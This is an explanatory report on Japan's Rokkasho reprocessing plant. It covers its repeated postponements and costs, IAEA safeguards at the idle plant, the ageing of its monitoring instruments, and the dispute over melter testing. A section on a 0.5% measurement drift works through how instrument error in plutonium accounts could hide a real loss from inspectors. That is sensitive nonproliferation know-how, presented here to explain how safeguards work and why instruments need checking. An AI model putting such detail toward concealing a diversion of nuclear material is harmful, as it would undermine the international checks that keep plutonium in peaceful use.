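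Meanwhile, the NRA had changed the earthquake requirements again by introducing a standard spectrum, a common description of how strongly the ground might shake at different frequencies in an earthquake from no known fault. JNFL applied in January 2022 to add this to its permit, and the NRA's staff had a draft decision ready in September 2023. The ground model was a separate problem, because it determined how any such earthquake would affect a particular building.

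On 23 August 2024, JNFL told Aomori Prefecture that it would miss its September target, and on 29 August it announced a new one, the financial year ending in March 2027. The company allowed eighteen months for the rest of the review, six for inspections and accident drills, and three for inspecting the melters and changing the pipes that discharge waste water to the sea. That came to 27 of the 31 months available. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, responded, "I wonder who can really trust it anymore," JAIF reported.

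### Twenty-seven postponements

Aomori Prefecture's chronology lists every change to the completion date. The table groups them and gives the reason or, for the 1990s, the main circumstance. Japan's financial year (FY) begins in April.

| Announced | New completion date | Reason or circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | December 1997 | Original target |
| 1990–1992, three changes | January 2000 | JNFL did not yet have permission to build |
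| January 1996 | January 2003 | Changes to the basic design, using French operating experience |
| April 1999 | July 2005 | Longer construction, with higher costs |
| September 2003 | July 2006 | Leaks at the storage pool and checks on quality control |
| 2005 to January 2009, ten changes | August 2009 | Delays in testing, earthquake-design errors, then melter faults |
| August 2009 and September 2010 | October 2010, then October 2012 | Melter faults |
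| Autumn 2012 | October 2013 | Melter trials still unfinished after the 2011 earthquake |
| November 2013 and January 2014 | Undecided, then October 2014 | New safety rules |
| October 2014 and November 2015 | March 2016, then first half of FY2018 | Safety review still under way |
| December 2017 | First half of FY2021 | Ageing equipment and the suspended review |
| August 2020 | First half of FY2022 | New cooling tower and other safety work |
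| September and December 2022 | Undecided, then first half of FY2024 | Slow review of detailed designs |
| August 2024 | FY2026 | New ground model and fuller design explanations |

When JNFL began building the plant in 1993, it had already moved the planned completion date to January 2000, although most accounts give the plan at that time as 1997. In May 1999, after JNFL changed the date to July 2005, the Atomic Energy Commission warned that any further change would damage trust in the government's nuclear policy. The chronology lists 23 later changes to the date.

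The list contains 28 changes, against the usual count of 27. The difference probably comes from November 2013, when JNFL withdrew its date and set a new one two months later. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms-control and nuclear experts, counted the change of December 2017 as the 23rd in *Rokkasho plant will not start until 2021* (2017), which matches the list if the November 2013 entry is left out. CNIC called the same change the 24th, and CNIC (2024) later acknowledged that the total depends on how you count.

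Equipment faults and the resulting repairs and tests explain most of the slip from July 2005 to October 2012. The earthquake and its aftermath then delayed the melter trials by about fourteen months. Nearly all the later delay arose under the new rules, which made a long review and some new construction unavoidable. By JNFL's own account, its weak submissions also lengthened the review. Both the rules and JNFL's submissions contributed to the delay over the ground model, since the NRA demanded a more rigorous earthquake design and JNFL had tried to meet that demand with an old model.

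These causes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how many years of delay each one caused. JNFL could have had perfect documents in 2016 and still have lacked a cooling tower with a tornado net. By 2024, though, it was waiting mainly for the review and did not expect the remaining construction to delay completion.

### The cost

JNFL's construction estimate was still 2.14 trillion yen in September 2003. By 2025 it had reached 3.7 trillion yen, or about $25 billion, according to IPFM's *Rokkasho costs rise again*. The whole project, including forty years of operation and eventual dismantling, was estimated at 15.6 trillion yen, or about $104 billion. The figures came from the public body that manages reprocessing funds, which attributed the latest increase to the new rules, further work for stable operation, the cost of maintaining the plant until its new completion date, and updated economic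 data.

If the plant ran at full capacity for all forty years, it would process 32,000 tonnes of fuel at an average cost of about 490 million yen a tonne. Each tonne would cost more if the plant processed less, because much of the spending does not depend on output.

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission presented the cost per kilowatt-hour, which makes it look much smaller. It cited a 2025 government estimate that reprocessing accounts for 0.58 yen of the 12.6 yen that a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity costs. Both presentations can be accurate, because a very large project may add little to the cost of each kilowatt-hour when it is spread over enough of them. But a small cost per unit does not settle whether customers get enough in return.

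### Whose fault was the delay?

Naohiro Masuda, JNFL's president, said "there was a gap" between what the company thought it had to explain and what the NRA wanted to know, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). JNFL was more self-critical in its own presentation, where it admitted that it had relied too much on old approvals and made too little use of recent data.

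IPFM's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* reported the NRA's concern that the project was "schedule-driven". The record partly supports this. JNFL appears to have tried to save time by reusing an approved ground model and explaining as few pieces of equipment as possible, and it had to redo both pieces of work.

JNFL had some excuse for the delays, because no company had taken a reprocessing plant through these rules before, and such a plant has far more items to review than a power station. JAIF gave the lack of precedent as a major reason for the delays. The NRA was also learning, and it changed the earthquake requirements after approving the basic design. But when JNFL forecast that the second application would take one year, it had already seen the first take two, so inexperience is a weaker excuse for the 2024 delay.

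In *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), Tatsujiro Suzuki, a Japanese nuclear policy specialist, looked for causes of the delays in how the project is organised. He argued that many of JNFL's senior executives come from its shareholders, especially power companies, and are not necessarily experts in reprocessing. He also pointed out that power companies must pay a reprocessing fee whether or not Rokkasho runs, and that their customers cover it. No independent body checks the rising cost estimates, and some shareholders are also contractors on the project. These arrangements reduce the financial pressure to get calculations right quickly, though they do not explain why a particular calculation was wrong.

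Other critics think Japan should not open the plant at all. Takubo and von Hippel, in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, noted that Japan already had 45.8 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2021, most of it in Britain and France. The power companies planned to use 0.7 tonnes a year in 2022–2024. They estimated that Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity, somewhat less than the 8 tonnes safeguards planners have generally assumed. At those rates the stock would grow by almost 6 tonnes a year. The companies said they would use about 6.6 tonnes a year by FY2030, but Takubo and von Hippel thought that plan was already out of date because two of the reactors it included faced new delays.

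The government and the power companies reply that reprocessing makes better use of uranium and reduces the volume and toxicity of the waste. In World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024), Kingo Hayashi, who chaired the power companies' federation, added that Japan has few energy resources and will need nuclear power to reach carbon neutrality.

This dispute over whether the plant is worth having helps explain why nobody cancelled the project or set a much later date, though not why the NRA rejected a ground model. Under an agreement with Aomori and Rokkasho village, JNFL would have to consider sending the spent fuel back to the power stations if reprocessing ran into severe difficulties. Many power stations have little room for it, so Suzuki saw the storage problem as one of the main reasons for continuing. A two-year delay is awkward for everyone involved,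 but announcing that the plant might need another ten years could have forced them to find somewhere else for the fuel.

### A date that was always close

From late 2001 until August 2024, the official completion date was always less than four years away, except for two periods of a few months when JNFL had no date. Throughout 2008 it was at most about four months away. In September 2024, JNFL reported that construction was about 99% complete and the active test about 96% complete. Such percentages are a poor guide to the time remaining, because the last 1% can include years of review.

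When a plant's completion date is near, its operator may repair old equipment rather than replace it. Suppose a set of instruments is wearing out, and JNFL would need eighteen months to order, install and test a new one. In January 2014, completion was nine months away, so the new set would have arrived after the planned opening, and patching up the old one would have seemed sensible. In October 2014, completion was seventeen months away, and the same reasoning would still have applied. A series of such decisions, each reasonable by itself, could have left the plant in 2024 with the same instruments, now ten years older.

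Rokkasho also cannot buy many of its parts off the shelf. In October 2024 the president of JAIF told a government committee that much of the equipment is used nowhere else in Japan and that much of it is imported. He asked for public support to develop domestic suppliers as a backup. A supplier is unlikely to keep a production line or trained staff for a plant whose opening is repeatedly postponed.

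The IAEA has the same difficulty with its monitors, and it does not control the schedule. It needs working detectors and trained inspectors before JNFL cuts more spent fuel. If it replaces a detector early, the new one may age for years with no fresh plutonium to measure, but if the agency waits, it may not be ready in time. CNIC complained that JNFL usually gave only about a month's notice of a postponement, which is too late to avoid most of the preparation. JNFL's work on the plant can also interfere with monitors already running. In January 2023, an electrical check put out all the lights in a fuel-handling cell for about two hours, and the IAEA suggested this might have affected its continuous monitoring of the spent fuel, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center (2023).

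In 2014 the official wait was nine months, so JNFL and the IAEA had reason to keep nearly everything ready to start. If JNFL had expected to wait more than ten years, they could have shut some systems down properly and planned replacements for the rest.

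## Safeguards at a stopped plant and the ageing of its monitors, 2008–2026

JNFL last cut spent fuel at Rokkasho in 2008 and last made glass in May 2013. The plutonium is still there, so inspectors have to account for it. The IAEA chose its instruments for an operating plant, but most of them have been in use for far longer while the plant was idle.

### What inspectors still have to verify

In April 2026 JNFL reported that the storage pool held about 2,968 tonnes of spent fuel, or 99% of its capacity. The company had shut down the main process, from the shears to the glass melters, but was still running the ventilation, liquid waste treatment and radiation monitoring because nuclear material from the active tests remained in the plant.

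Most of the plutonium at Rokkasho is in the spent fuel pool. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* lists 30,651 kg of plutonium at the country's reprocessing facilities, which include Tokai. Subtracting the 3.6 tonnes that JNFL separated in the tests leaves about 27 tonnes, nearly all of it in Rokkasho's spent fuel. This plutonium makes up about 0.9% of the fuel's weight, close to the 0.82% that JNFL recovered early in the active tests.

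Spent fuel is the easiest part to verify, because the assemblies are still whole. JNFL has received no fuel since the financial year ending in March 2017, so the detectors in the unloading canals have had no new assemblies to check.

The MOX powder remains in its monitored store. Uranium powder has a separate store, where four cameras cover the route to the storage bays. Ehinger and Johnson explained that inspectors also seal a block onto the rail of each full bay, so that the transfer machine cannot reach the bottles.

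The stored powder changes even if nobody touches it, because its plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. More than half of the plutonium-241 that JNFL separated has already decayed, and the accounts have to allow for this loss. Americium also alters the radiation from a canister, so an inspector should expect a different reading in 2026 than in 2006.

Solutions and liquid waste are harder to verify. JAEA reported in 2010 that each tank at a plutonium conversion facility at Tokai normally lost about 0.1 litres of water a day, or more, through evaporation, which is at least 36 litres a year. The plutonium stays behind, so the solution becomes more concentrated. If a tank started with 1,000 litres containing 200 kg of plutonium, an inspector who multiplied the new volume after a year by the old concentration would underestimate the plutonium by about 7 kg, almost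 one significant quantity. The inspector therefore needs a new sample even if nobody has touched the tank.

Inspectors must also confirm that nobody is secretly running the plant. The stoppage makes this easier, because any large transfer of solution now needs an explanation. But JNFL still moves liquids for waste treatment and maintenance, so inspectors cannot treat every change as suspicious.

### Inspection effort then and now

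The public record does not show whether the ten-day, monthly and fourteen-month checks from the active tests continue at the idle plant, or which measures the IAEA has suspended. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) states only that inspectors adapted safeguards to the operating status of each facility kept shut by safety reviews.

The ten-day balances and the measurements of dissolved fuel, powder and glass have probably stopped or become much rarer, because no plutonium is entering or leaving the process and there are no new batches to measure. The cameras, seals and tank monitors are still needed. According to the NRA's summary, the IAEA, the Japanese government's safeguards office and the Nuclear Material Control Center meet daily at Rokkasho, and inspectors can make short-notice visits to confirm how the plant is operating.

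Japan's inspectors spent 717 person-days at three reprocessing facilities in 2025 and 724 in 2024. That is about three people each working day, and more than a third of the national total of 1,954 person-days. They spent only 183 person-days at 55 power reactor facilities. The figures do not separate Rokkasho from Tokai or include IAEA inspectors. No comparable figure for the active tests is public, so the size of any reduction at Rokkasho is unknown.

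The stoppage is only one reason for fewer inspections. The IAEA has applied "integrated safeguards" in Japan since September 2004, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. This system allows the IAEA to make fewer inspections because it has concluded that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) reports that the IAEA has reached this conclusion every year since 2003.

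Inspectors would have much more work if JNFL restarted the plant. In 2025, the Nuclear Material Control Center analysed 169 inspection samples from all of Japan, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和7年（2025年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026). The NRA expanded its safeguards office into a division in July 2025 to prepare for Rokkasho's completion, and added four inspector posts in the 2025 financial year and three in 2026. The NRA says Japan already accounts for more than 20% of the IAEA's inspection person-days worldwide.

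The IAEA is also reviewing its approach to Japan. In April 2026 NRA officials told plant operators that the IAEA was considering taking more samples for chemical analysis during the inventory checks it makes at reprocessing plants between the full annual checks. The IAEA hoped to introduce the new approach in 2027.

### The 2011 earthquake

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut Rokkasho's outside power, and the plant switched to emergency diesel generators. The NRA's summary does not mention any damage to the plant's monitors or gaps in their data. It records that the IAEA had resumed normal safeguards by August 2011 at every Japanese facility except the two Fukushima power stations, but gives no separate date for Rokkasho.

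The effect of a long blackout is much better documented at Fukushima Daiichi. When inspectors first returned in October 2011, they found that surveillance cameras had failed at several fuel pools and one reactor. Seals, which need no mains power, had survived on the dry storage casks even though the tsunami had flooded the building. The IAEA installed battery-operated cameras, but these could not replace the footage missing from the previous months.

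Inspectors therefore had to verify the fuel again, but they could not start at once because the cranes were not working. At the shared storage pool alone, they had 6,375 assemblies to check and did not finish until July 2012. Based on typical assembly weights, Rokkasho's pool holds roughly 12,000 assemblies, so a similar gap there could create almost twice as much work.

Backup batteries can keep a monitor running until the generators start. An instrument also needs to record the interruption and restart with the correct time, because if the clocks on two tank monitors differ, a normal transfer can look like a loss from one tank and an unexplained arrival in the other. A state-of-health log that shows the power failing throughout a building helps an inspector distinguish a blackout from someone switching off a single camera.

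### Neutron detectors and their electronics

Electronics age even when a plant is idle. The best-documented case at Rokkasho is the system of 142 neutron detectors in the powder section. The detectors are connected to thirty electronic units called hubs, which supply their power, collect their signals and pass them on. Each hub serves up to eight detectors, all of which could be lost to the system if it failed.

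JNFL imported this equipment in 2000, six years before the active tests. Tamura and Sampei reported in a 2018 JNFL presentation, *An improvement of maintainability and reliability for Safeguards equipment in RRP*, that the company could no longer buy spare components because production had ended. Technicians also took a long time to find the faulty part when the system failed. JNFL planned new hubs that could diagnose their own faults, and aimed to finish installing them in 2020. The public record does not show whether it did.

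The detectors can also fail. Each contains helium-3, a gas that produces an electrical pulse when it absorbs a neutron. The gas can leak from its tube, moisture can get into a connector, or the voltage can drift. State-of-health data may show a wrong voltage or sudden electrical noise, but a slow fall in the count rate is harder to interpret, because removing plutonium would also lower the count.

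Neighbouring detectors help to distinguish removed material from a loss of detector sensitivity. In the earlier example of two process boxes, taking 1 kg from the first box would lower the first detector's reading by 100 counts a second and the second's by 20. If the first detector had instead lost sensitivity, only its reading would fall.

In the 2014 financial year, the NRA commissioned tests on neutron instruments that the IAEA and Japan will use at the MOX fuel factory being built beside Rokkasho. Engineers at JAEA's Tokai site studied how to recognise a failed helium-3 tube and how far readings could vary over the long term before they needed investigation. They had the advantage of working on equipment that was not yet installed in a nuclear plant.

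### Pressure sensors

Little public information exists on how often the IAEA has replaced pressure sensors at Rokkasho. JAEA's 2010 report gives a much fuller record from Tokai, where eight sensors measured the contents of four plutonium tanks.

The manufacturer expected each sensor to last about ten years. One failed after seven years, in 2000, and another after fifteen, in 2008. JAEA also replaced a third sensor in 2008, after 24 years of use, before it could fail. The other five were still working normally after more than fifteen years.

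An ageing sensor usually gave unstable readings during calibration shortly before it failed. After the failure in 2008, JAEA looked back through its monthly records and found an earlier sign. Each sensor contains a quartz element whose vibration frequency depends on pressure. In the failing sensor, the frequency at zero pressure had shifted rapidly before the readings became unstable. JAEA found a weaker shift in the 24-year-old sensor, so it replaced that sensor early.

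Temperature can also shift a healthy sensor's zero point. To control this, JAEA kept the sensors in a water bath and installed valves that could disconnect them from the tank and reset the zero. In 2004 it rearranged the pipes, which cut the time needed to replace a sensor from about two days to one hour. JAEA could then use each sensor until it wore out, because replacing it no longer caused a long interruption.

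Sometimes the fault is in the measuring tube rather than the sensor. Solids can collect near the end of the tube and narrow the opening, so the air needs more pressure to get out. At Tokai, the readings usually changed over several hours and fluctuated increasingly. Staff could clear the tube with nitric acid and bursts of compressed air, but the blockages tended to return.

*Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014) described new hardware and software for collecting data from the IAEA's own pressure gauges on Rokkasho's twelve most important tanks. The upgrade added backup components, so that one fault was less likely to stop the system, and let inspectors calibrate the gauges in place with portable equipment. The paper's summary did not mention replacing the gauges.

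The IAEA depends on JNFL to maintain the sensors for the other eighty vessels. In April 2026 the NRA was considering rules that would define an operator's duty to maintain equipment used for safeguards and allow the NRA to order improvements if an operator neglected that duty. Such rules would be useful at Rokkasho, where a sensor can be good enough for JNFL to keep an idle tank safe but not accurate enough for an inspector's plutonium balance.

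### Cameras, seals, batteries and cables

No public record gives replacement dates for these parts at Rokkasho. The table describes how such parts generally fail and the signs inspectors can look for.

| Part | Common causes of failure | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Radiation damage, a clouded window or failed memory | White specks, a dim picture or missing frames |
| Metal seal | Corrosion or accidental damage | None until an inspector examines it |
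| Electronic seal | A flat battery or broken loop | A low-battery warning or a recorded opening |
| Backup battery | Loss of capacity with age | Often none until a test draws power from it |
| Cable or connector | Brittle insulation or corrosion | Electrical noise or an intermittent signal |

An old backup battery can show a normal voltage but run down within minutes when the power fails. JAEA replaced the batteries at Tokai at the manufacturer's recommended intervals instead of waiting for a fault. Cables can also be hard to assess. One of the portable testers that Ehinger and Johnson listed locates a break in an optical fibre by sending light along it and using the reflections.

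State-of-health data have limits too. During the two-hour lighting failure in a fuel-handling cell in January 2023, a camera could have had power, a working memory and the correct time while recording only darkness, so inspectors have to check the picture as well as the equipment. In its later reviews of the incident, JNFL examined how safety, security and safeguards staff worked together. By November 2023 it was using the lighting failure as its test case for finding problems in how they divided tasks.

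Other incidents also involved poor communication. In April 2026 the NRA told operators across Japan that they had not always shared information properly when something blocked a camera's view, equipment failed or unplanned work became necessary. It asked them to warn the IAEA beforehand wherever possible. Even a well-maintained camera can leave a gap in surveillance if a worker parks a trolley in front of it.

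### Computers, the laboratory and staff

A computer can become unusable for safeguards while it still runs. Once the vendor stops supporting its operating system, newly discovered security flaws may go unfixed. The old monitoring program may not run on a new machine, and a replacement program may not read the old data. These are general problems, and the public record does not show which unsupported programs, if any, inspectors still use at Rokkasho.

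Two replacements have been publicly reported. The 2014 upgrade changed the software that runs the IAEA's tank instruments. JNFL also replaced its own control computers in the building that receives and stores spent fuel, as it reported in 2017 in *The Completion of Renewing the DCS at the F institution*. It kept the building in service during the work, which shows that it could modernise part of the plant without shutting that part down. However, those computers controlled operations and were not the inspectors' system.

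In 2020 the IAEA recommended a quality management system at the inspectors' laboratory, and in 2022 the NRA inspected the laboratory to see how the Nuclear Material Control Center was putting this into practice. Quality management matters more when the work is infrequent, because staff may go months without practising a procedure they would use daily at a busy plant.

There is also a plan in case inspectors lose the use of the on-site laboratory altogether. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* explains that an operating plant would produce too many samples to send elsewhere, so JNFL agreed to let inspectors' samples be analysed in its own laboratory. Inspectors would still get results, but they would rely on a laboratory run by the company they are checking, so they would need to control the samples and measurements closely.

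Experienced staff are harder to replace than computers. The IAEA's Rokkasho project had five successive leaders between 1991 and 2006 and about 35 members in its final stage. Ehinger and Johnson warned that it would always be difficult to keep experienced staff and a record of what they had done. An inspector who was 40 when the active tests began would be 60 in 2026. If the last person who understood an unusual alarm setting has retired, the equipment's self-tests cannot detect that loss of knowledge.

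The Nuclear Material Control Center lists on-site training for IAEA inspectors at Rokkasho among Japan's support projects from September 2023. New inspectors can learn the layout and practise with the instruments there, but they cannot yet see normal production.

### Returning an instrument to full service

After a repair or a long idle period, inspectors need to re-validate an instrument, which means showing again that it does what they originally accepted it as doing. The IAEA has not published a complete procedure for Rokkasho, but the usual order is to inspect the instrument, calibrate it, compare the old and new equipment, check the data's authenticity, recover the baseline and accept the instrument.

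Inspection covers every step from the material to the recorded measurement. During annual maintenance at Tokai, technicians closed the valves between the pressure system and the tank, swabbed the pipes for contamination, and cleaned or replaced worn parts. They then pumped in air, waited ten minutes for its temperature to settle and watched the pressure for another five. A change of more than 1% would have suggested a leak.

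JAEA calibrated the sensor against a device in which known weights press on a piston to create a known pressure. JAEA allowed the two to differ by at most 2 pascals, or about 0.012% of the roughly 17,000 pascals that a full tank produced. The monthly check took half an hour.

Neutron counters need a suitable radioactive source. When JAEA improved a counter for plutonium samples at Tokai, it first checked the detector's response and voltage settings, then made a reference source from MOX pellets. It calibrated the counter with solutions of known concentration and compared three ways of calculating the result. It aimed for an uncertainty of 1% or less.

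The reference sources used to test detectors also weaken with age. Californium-252, which engineers often use to test neutron counters, has a half-life of about 2.6 years, so a source made in 2006 would emit neutrons at less than 1% of its original rate in 2026. Unless technicians correct for that decay or replace the source, they could mistake a weak source for a failing detector.

The next step is to run the old and new equipment together. If two sets of electronics receive the same pulses from one detector, their counts should agree almost exactly. Two separate detectors will differ by chance even when both work perfectly. The relative uncertainty in the difference between them is

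√(2 ÷ number of counts in each detector)

Each detector needs about 720,000 counts to reveal a difference of 0.5% at three standard deviations. At 100 counts a second, that takes two hours, so a comparison of a few minutes could miss the fault. The method also requires the old instrument to be working, which is a good reason to replace it before it fails.

Inspectors then check that the data are authentic, because even a perfectly calibrated instrument is of little use to the IAEA if someone can replace its readings on the way to the inspectors' computer. They may examine tamper-resistant enclosures, test the encryption and trace a signal to confirm it comes from the declared sensor. Ehinger and Johnson recommended independent attempts to find weaknesses in every system.

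Recovering the baseline means establishing what normal readings look like now. Inspectors cannot simply reuse old records at Rokkasho, because the material has changed. About half of the curium-244 present in 2008 had decayed into plutonium by 2026. The waste in the earlier example, with 30 g of curium and 60 g of plutonium, would contain about 15 g of curium and 75 g of plutonium after 18 years. If inspectors still assumed 2 g of plutonium for each gram of curium, they would calculate only 30 g of plutonium. They need a fresh analysis of the liquid before JNFL turns it into glass.

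While the plant is idle, tank monitors can show steady levels and slow evaporation, but not whether the software still recognises a normal transfer. The next good opportunity to check this will be the confirmation run, in which JNFL will process the solutions and liquid waste already in the plant. In July 2026 JNFL said it now intended to start the run before completion instead of afterwards. During the run, inspectors could compare real transfers with the patterns recorded in the active tests.

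Finally, the IAEA and Japan's inspectors must each accept the equipment they share. They also need a record of the new settings, the remaining uncertainty and the available spare parts, because the people who next repair the instrument may not have been there when it was accepted.

### How a 0.5% drift enters the accounts

Suppose an idle tank contains 1,000 litres of solution with 200 g of plutonium per litre, or 200 kg in total. Ignore evaporation for the moment. During the year, the volume reading drifts upwards by 0.5%, so the tank appears to hold 1,005 litres and 201 kg of plutonium. With no receipts or shipments, the balance is

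MUF = 200 + 0 − 0 − 201 = −1 kg

The accounts show an apparent gain of 1 kg. If someone had removed 1 kg of plutonium, the drift would have hidden the loss.

The following year, the opening and closing figures are both 201 kg, so MUF returns to zero although the reading is still wrong. When JNFL empties the tank into a downstream one that measures accurately, the second tank's reading is 200 kg and the accounts show a loss of 1 kg, perhaps many years after the drift began.

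The same error would matter much more in the input accountancy tank of a plant running at full capacity. If that tank's measurements were 0.5% low all year, JNFL would record 7,960 kg of plutonium instead of 8,000 kg. This would reduce MUF by 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The yearly alarm threshold would still be about 132 kg, so, ignoring random error, a real loss would have to reach about 172 kg before MUF crossed it.

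Tokai's monthly calibration would have caught this error if the pressure sensor had caused it. A shift of 0.5% in a reading of 17,000 pascals is 85 pascals, more than forty times the permitted difference. But the sensor was disconnected from the tank during calibration, so the check could not reveal a partly blocked tube or a change in the relationship between pressure and volume. JAEA therefore also recalibrated its input tank each year by adding measured amounts of nitric acid.

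Evaporation can also help reveal drift. At 0.1 litres a day, the example tank would lose 5 litres in fifty days, enough to cancel the 0.5% drift and make the volume appear unchanged. An inspector who knew how fast that tank normally lost water should find the steady reading suspicious.

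## Checking old equipment that workers cannot reach, 2024–2026

Before the plant is completed, JNFL has to show that pipes and vessels it installed around 2001 still match their approved design. Much of this equipment is in shielded cells that were contaminated with dissolved fuel during the active tests, so workers cannot go in to inspect it.

Under Japanese law, the operator, JNFL, carries out the inspections. It compares each item with the design and with the NRA's technical standards, and NRA inspectors then check its work. JNFL defines completion as the moment it receives the NRA's certificate. In a presentation to Aomori Prefecture in February 2026, the company listed checks on materials, installation, dimensions, leaks and performance. It gave the example of an outdoor exhaust duct, where an inspector looks for rust and peeling paint, measures the distance between the supports, and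 uses a mirror to see into high or narrow places.

Inspectors cannot do this beside a glass melter. In April 2026 an NRA official told Atsuko Masano, a Japanese journalist, that radiation-resistant cameras watch for leaks there instead. That month, JNFL told the NRA that the brick damaged during the failed trials did not matter. An anti-nuclear group in Osaka wants JNFL to account for the missing piece of brick in its earthquake calculations for the melter. That is a fair request, because camera images of the damage cannot show how the melter would behave in an earthquake.

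### Explaining the design

JNFL cannot finish the inspections until the NRA has approved the detailed design. Jiji Press reported that when the company announced its latest postponement in August 2024, it promised to finish explaining the design by November 2025 and expected approval by March 2026. At the end of April 2026 it still had 26 of about 700 items to explain. It finished explaining them on 8 June, more than six months late.

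JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年6月8日時点）* (2026), one of a series of progress reports, shows that the earthquake design alone covered 2,508 devices, 14,215 sections of pipe and 199 valves. On 8 June JNFL presented results for 2,478 of the devices and all but eleven of the pipe sections. It could present so many in one meeting because it had already agreed common design rules with the NRA and worked through a few representative items.

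The number of devices grew during the review, while the number of pipe sections hardly changed. The September 2025 edition listed 1,717 devices and the February 2026 edition listed 1,910. The final figure was 46% higher than the one nine months earlier, so a completion percentage calculated in September would have been misleading.

After the explanations, JNFL still had to put everything into an amended application, which it expected to take three to four months, and Kyodo reported that there was no end to the review in sight. By 7 September the company had submitted all 58 supporting documents on the ground and earthquakes, but none of those on measurement and control systems, the control room or radiation monitoring. Power companies had sent about thirty extra staff since late July to help with the paperwork.

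### What records can prove

When an inspector cannot reach a vessel to measure it, JNFL relies on past inspection results and maintenance records. It calls this substitute inspection. These records are strong evidence for properties that do not change over time. For example, if a 2001 certificate shows that a pipe is made of the right steel, and nobody has replaced the pipe, it is still made of that steel.

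Records are much weaker evidence of the equipment's present condition. A pressure test from 2001 cannot show what nitric acid has done to a weld since then. Records can also be wrong. Until 2017, JNFL's staff filled in one log for the wrong pit.

The company relied less on records as the discussions went on. In its slides for the NRA meeting of 7 September 2026, it said it would normally inspect installation and appearance directly, because equipment could have deteriorated. It also added checks on the main welds of existing equipment. For vessels that corrode, it would use measurements of their current wall thickness, which it said was still within the design margin.

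A thickness measurement is better evidence than an old certificate, but someone has to interpret it. Suppose a vessel needs walls 10 mm thick, JNFL built them 14 mm thick, and they now measure 13.5 mm. That is a loss of 0.02 mm a year over about 25 years, and at that rate the remaining 3.5 mm margin would last 175 years. But the vessel held hot acid for only about two of those years. If nearly all the loss happened then, the rate in operation was 0.25 mm a year and the margin would last 14 years of operation, well short of the plant's planned 40. The measurement also applies only to the spot measured, and corrosion may be faster at a weld a metre away.

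JNFL moved furthest from relying on records in its checks for leaks. In June it planned to run real solution through the systems still in use and was studying how far it could do the same elsewhere. By September its policy was to check vessels and pipes other than the melters with real solutions wherever possible, as part of the compulsory inspection. This requires test-use approval, the NRA's permission to use equipment with nuclear material before its inspections are complete. JNFL must finish certain other inspections to get that approval.

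Running liquid through a pipe shows directly whether it leaks, if the test lasts long enough. The leak of January 2009 began at about 0.7 litres an hour, so a one-hour test using the same gauges would almost certainly have missed it. A camera pointed at the joint would have found it much sooner, so a list of which joints the cameras can see is as important as the liquid test.

JNFL also cannot tell from a leak test how long a vessel will remain sound. It needs the thickness measurements for that, since a thin wall may hold liquid today and fail next year. If a test with real solution fails, plutonium or fission products would end up on the floor of a cell that nobody can enter. But using water also has a drawback in a system that already contains plutonium solution, since JNFL would have to treat the diluted liquid afterwards.

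JNFL has to organise these inspections for about 6,000 installations. It plans to list every design requirement for each one and choose an inspection to match. For example, it would check that a required device is there, or that the dimensions used in a strength calculation are correct. The list should reveal any requirement that has no inspection, but a substitute inspection would still be weaker than a direct one.

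### Does the melter have to work before completion?

In 2025 JNFL still planned to inspect the melters with real high-level waste before completion. 美浜の会ニュース, the Osaka group's newsletter, reported that the work would start around October 2026 and last about six weeks. The company had not decided how many canisters to fill.

On 22 December 2025 JNFL told the NRA that it did not need to demonstrate the melters' processing capacity as part of the compulsory inspection, and proposed doing so after completion instead. JNFL would still check that the melters could contain molten glass safely, but would use imitation waste.

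JNFL had a legal argument, because in 2013 Japan stopped requiring reprocessing plants to meet their stated capacity and now regulates safety functions. A slow melter is a commercial problem for its owner and need not be dangerous. However, Kiyoko Shimada, a campaigner from the Osaka group, pointed out that in 2020 the NRA had told the public, in its replies to comments on the basic design, that JNFL would confirm the performance of the glass-making equipment in the compulsory inspection and that the NRA would check the result.

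The change also helped JNFL's schedule, which had set aside three months near the end for the melter inspection and pipe work. JNFL's June 2026 progress report said the inspection could take place before the accident drills finished because it would use imitation waste. Four days later, Kansai Electric, a power company that depends on Rokkasho to take its spent fuel, told Fukui Prefecture that doing this work alongside the drills was one reason the completion target had not changed. JNFL therefore had a strong reason to prefer the legal argument, though this does not make the argument wrong.

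A member of Aomori's prefectural assembly told Jiji Press that the plant would be complete "only after confirming that the melting furnace works properly". That is hard to dispute if "complete" has its ordinary meaning. The melter stopped the active tests for years, and nobody could judge from a certificate that left out its performance whether the plant could do its job.

Imitation waste contains no radioactive material and none of the platinum-group metals that had thickened the glass. In a list of questions for the NRA that the environmental group FoE Japan published, campaigners recalled that during the earlier tests glass had come out at an angle and escaped from the canister. They argued that this was a failure of containment caused by the metals, and that JNFL therefore needed real waste even for the safety inspection.

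Imitation waste makes real molten glass, so a test with it can show whether the melter's body leaks and whether operators can stop a pour. It could also reveal a nozzle that is too cool, which JNFL blamed for the bent stream of July 2008. But it cannot show whether glass thickened by metals will pour straight, so the inspection JNFL proposed would leave out the conditions most likely to disturb the pour.

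### The NRA meeting of 20 May

Commissioners discussed the proposal on 20 May 2026, according to Masano, whose slides quote the NRA's summary of the meeting. They soon turned from the melter to the liquid waste left from the active tests. Commissioner Nagasaki asked colleagues to consider how to reduce the plant's overall risk. Chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka agreed that a large quantity of liquid waste would be a very high risk and said a reprocessing plant had to treat as much of it as possible.

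Yamanaka also wanted JNFL to state in its safety rules how it would check for leaks and what it would do if a melter became blocked. An NRA official replied that JNFL already had procedures for blockages, based on the active tests, but that the NRA needed to check whether they were still suitable. Another official pointed out that the existing rules predated the post-Fukushima standards.

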